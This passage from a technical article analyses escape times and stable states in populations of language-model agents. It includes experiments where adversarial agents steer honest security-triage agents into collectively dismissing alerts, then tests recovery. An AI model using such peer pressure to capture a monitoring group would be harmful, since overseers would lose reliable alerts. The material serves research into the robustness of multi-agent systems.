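Many captures may be chance runs of dismissals around a shifted average. To check this, the researchers calculated how many captures to expect in 20 rounds if every honest agent chose at random with the forecast probability. With three adversaries, they expected 2.5 captures in eight runs and observed 2; with four, they expected 5.6 and observed 3. Capture also occurred in one of eight runs without adversaries. In another test, the researchers removed the adversaries after a capture, leaving six honest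 agents. All four groups soon stopped meeting the capture criterion, but met it again about 50 rounds later.

The threshold is also uneven in small groups. With four adversaries, capture requires six of the eight honest agents to dismiss, or exactly 75 per cent. With five, it requires six of seven, or 86 per cent. In early tests, with four runs for each number of adversaries, captures fell from four to two when the researchers added a fifth.

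Magistrali and Shani say they chose this threshold as a working definition and did not derive it from an escape law. Their equation gives an average, not a barrier or a time to capture. The time to reach such a threshold can still grow exponentially with N, even when there is only one stable state. If each agent independently dismisses 67 per cent of the time, at least three-quarters of the agents will dismiss at once about 27 per cent of the time in a population of 24, but less than 1 per cent of the time in a population of 240. An experimenter therefore has to check whether a population stays in the new state after crossing the threshold or drifts back.

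### One stable state or two

A population can have two stable states only if the slope of F(m) exceeds 1 somewhere. In Magistrali and Shani's equation, the slope is at most five times the largest step in g, which gives a bound of 0.904. Their fitted model therefore has a single stable state, with or without adversaries. The 95 per cent interval for the bound runs from 0.783 to 1.021, so the data do not quite rule out a slope above 1. However, the largest step in g depends on the 185 decisions made with five remembered dismissals. The steepest slope was about 0.61 over the range of m that the model can sustain without adversaries.

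Recovery tests supported the existence of a single stable state. In each group of 12, the researchers made six agents adversarial for either 5 or 30 rounds, then replaced those six with new honest agents. By the end of 30 more rounds, average dismissal was 0.529 after the short attack and 0.531 after the long one, close to the levels before the attacks (0.529 and 0.543). But replacing half the group with agents that have no memories would also help it leave a second stable state, if one existed, so a stricter test kept the former adversaries, made them honest and gave them memories from the captured state. In four runs, average dismissal returned to 0.546.

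De Marzo and colleagues, by contrast, found two stable states for many models and opinion pairs. Several differences in design could explain this.

The forecast depends partly on how many opinions each agent sees. In De Marzo and colleagues' study, each agent reads every other agent's opinion, and the steepest slope of the adoption curve equals the conformity β. If such agents saw only five randomly chosen opinions, chance variation in the sample would flatten their average response. Without a bias, a slope of 1.5 would fall to about 1.14, and a slope of 1.2 would fall to just under 1, which would remove the second stable state.

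Giving agents evidence to judge may also matter. De Marzo and colleagues presented pairs of opinions with no supporting evidence, while the security agents had an alert to judge. In the second security scenario, an agent whose five remembered partners had all chosen to dismiss still escalated a third of the time, so a consensus on dismissal could not sustain itself.

A lower sampling temperature makes the model's answers less random, which could make responses steeper. Magistrali and Shani sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and De Marzo and colleagues at 0.2. Recalculating the bound for a temperature of 0.2 gives 1.19, which would allow two stable states but does not show that they exist. De Marzo and colleagues found no significant change in their curves between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, so this explanation looks weaker.

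The choice of model alone could explain why the security agents had only one stable state. They ran on Llama 3.1 8B, which also had only one stable state in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment on gender self-identification. Only the security agents were rewarded for matching, but this is an unlikely explanation because the reward should encourage conformity. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time.

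### Plotting escape times against population size

The mean escape time should grow as exp(N × barrier), where the barrier is per agent. An experimenter can test this by measuring the mean escape time at several population sizes and plotting its logarithm against N. If the theory holds, the points approach a straight line whose slope is the barrier per agent. The tests with 24 and 48 agents don't measure this barrier, because the forecast average hardly depends on N. With half the agents adversarial, that average is 0.717 for 12 agents and 0.707 for 48.

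Passaro and colleagues provide suitable data from simulations that use the choice probabilities of Llama 3.1 70B. For two pairs of words, large well-mixed populations stay divided. Flint and colleagues had found that for "more" and "less", even full agreement on either word is unstable in an infinite population. Smaller populations eventually agree by chance. The table gives the mean number of rounds they took to agree, over 200 runs at each population size N, where a round is N pairwise meetings.

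| Words | Who meets whom | 100 agents | 200 agents | Slope of ln(time) per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| young/old | Everyone | 187 | 2,160 | 0.024 |
| more/less | Everyone | 955 | 189,000 | 0.053 |
| young/old | Four fixed neighbours | 38 | 51 | 0.003 |
| more/less | Four fixed neighbours | 42 | 87 | 0.007 |

In the well-mixed populations, doubling N multiplied the time by 12 for one pair and by 198 for the other. Chance alone would only double it, since Tanaka derives a consensus time under drift that is proportional to N when measured in rounds. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports another case without an apparent barrier, in which the number of interactions before agreement grew roughly as N to the power 1.3 or 1.4 between 3 and 24 agents. Power-law growth like this appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, but flattens out when only the time axis is.

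Measurements at two population sizes give a slope but can't show whether the logarithm of the time follows a straight line. The factor in front of the exponential can also bend the line slightly. In the earlier coexistence example, the exact times were 246 generations for 50 agents and 3,590 for 100, which gives a slope of 0.054, compared with a true barrier of 0.0625. Extending that line to 400 agents gives a time that is a sixth of the true value. In theory, the factor in front falls as 1/√N in this case, so plotting the logarithm of (time × √N) is better. The slope is then 0.061, and the estimate for 400 agents is about a third too short. For a switch between two mixed states, the factor doesn't depend on N, so no correction is needed.

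Extrapolation also magnifies sampling errors. If each of the two means came from 20 observed escapes, the standard error at 400 agents would be a factor of about 8 in either direction. With 200 escapes at each size, it would be a factor of about 2. Using more widely spaced population sizes would reduce it further.

An experimenter who can't vary N can vary the barrier instead. *Rare events in population genetics* (2010) did this in a model where genetic recombination stops a fitter type from spreading. In theory, the logarithm of the escape time grows as the 3/2 power of the distance from the point where the barrier disappears, and simulations agreed well. With AI agents, one could lower the barrier by adding a few committed agents, measure the escape times for different numbers of committed agents, and extrapolate to zero. The number has to stay below the critical mass, where the barrier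 disappears. In Qwen populations with a committed group at the critical mass, Flint and colleagues found that the changeover became more predictable as N rose from 100 to 10,000.

### Runs that end without an escape

Runs that haven't escaped when an experiment stops are called censored. Leaving them out makes the estimated mean escape time too short. Suppose 20 runs last up to 1,000 generations each, and eight escape after 450 generations on average. The correct estimate for exponentially distributed waits is the total time observed divided by the number of escapes, which is (8 × 450 + 12 × 1,000)/8, or 1,950 generations, compared with 450 if only the runs that escaped are averaged.

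If no run escapes, the runs give only a lower bound on the mean escape time. With a true mean of τ, the chance of no escape in 20 runs of 1,000 generations is exp(−20,000/τ). This is 5 per cent when τ is 20,000/2.996, or about 6,700 generations, so the mean is above that at 95 per cent confidence. ReliaWiki's *1P-Exponential Data Analysis with No Failures* gives the equivalent formula that reliability engineers use, 2 × total time divided by the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom.

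Such a bound can rule out a forecast of 1,000 generations but can't distinguish 10,000 from 10 billion. AFIT's *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data Best Practice* warns that a bound from a test without failures may be too low to help a decision-maker. The same bound on escape time also gives a weaker bound on the barrier per agent when the population is larger. With a factor of 22 in front of the exponential, as in the earlier opinion example, a mean above 6,700 generations implies a barrier of at least 0.11 per agent for 50 agents, but only 0.03 for 200. The experimenter learns more by testing populations small enough to escape during the test.

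Censored results should appear on the plot as lower bounds. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) uses upward arrows for conditions where at least one run did not reach consensus in time.

### Signs of a wrong model

The theory assumes that the chance of escape depends only on the population's present state. Once the population has settled into its long-lived state, the time until escape should therefore be exponentially distributed, with a standard deviation about equal to its mean.

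Passaro and colleagues' results for "more" and "less" with four fixed neighbours don't fit this pattern. With 1,000 agents, 10 per cent of runs reached agreement within 100,000 rounds. If the chance of reaching agreement had been the same in every round, half of these successful runs would have taken more than about 49,000 rounds, but their median was 508. The agents in these runs probably agreed before a lasting mixture had formed, so the runs are of little use for estimating how long that mixture lasts.

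In the same population, the slope changes with N. The slope between 100 and 200 agents predicts a mean of about 31,000 rounds for 1,000 agents, in which case 96 per cent of runs should have finished. The slope may change because a barrier matters only in larger populations, while ordinary settling takes up most of the time in small ones. It can also change because agents respond differently in larger groups, as some models did when they had to read longer lists of opinions.

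Memory can also make the theory fail. To check for it, an experimenter can prepare populations with the same n but different histories and compare their escape times. Magistrali and Shani ran a test of this kind, comparing 5 and 30 rounds of attack. Attack length made almost no difference in the main scenario, but in the second the final averages differed by 0.024, slightly more than the preset limit of 0.022.

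Memory can change the barrier as well as the speed of the process. *Escape from a metastable state in non-Markovian population dynamics* (2024) shows that the barrier gains an extra term when the waits between births follow a power law instead of an exponential distribution. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) excludes unlimited memory because early interactions would stay informative forever, making the effects of memory hard to separate from those of run length. With unlimited memory, the chance of escape may keep changing as the agents' histories grow, so no single mean describes it.

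The logs should also record how many agents switch at each step. In the basic model, n passes through every intermediate value, so a jump from 50 to 5 in one update suggests a shared cause, such as a new release. Weaker correlations can be detected in ordinary fluctuations, because they keep the variance of the average choice from falling as 1/N. In Magistrali and Shani's populations without adversaries, N times the variance stayed close to 0.05 for 12, 24 and 48 agents, which shows no sign of such correlations at these sizes.
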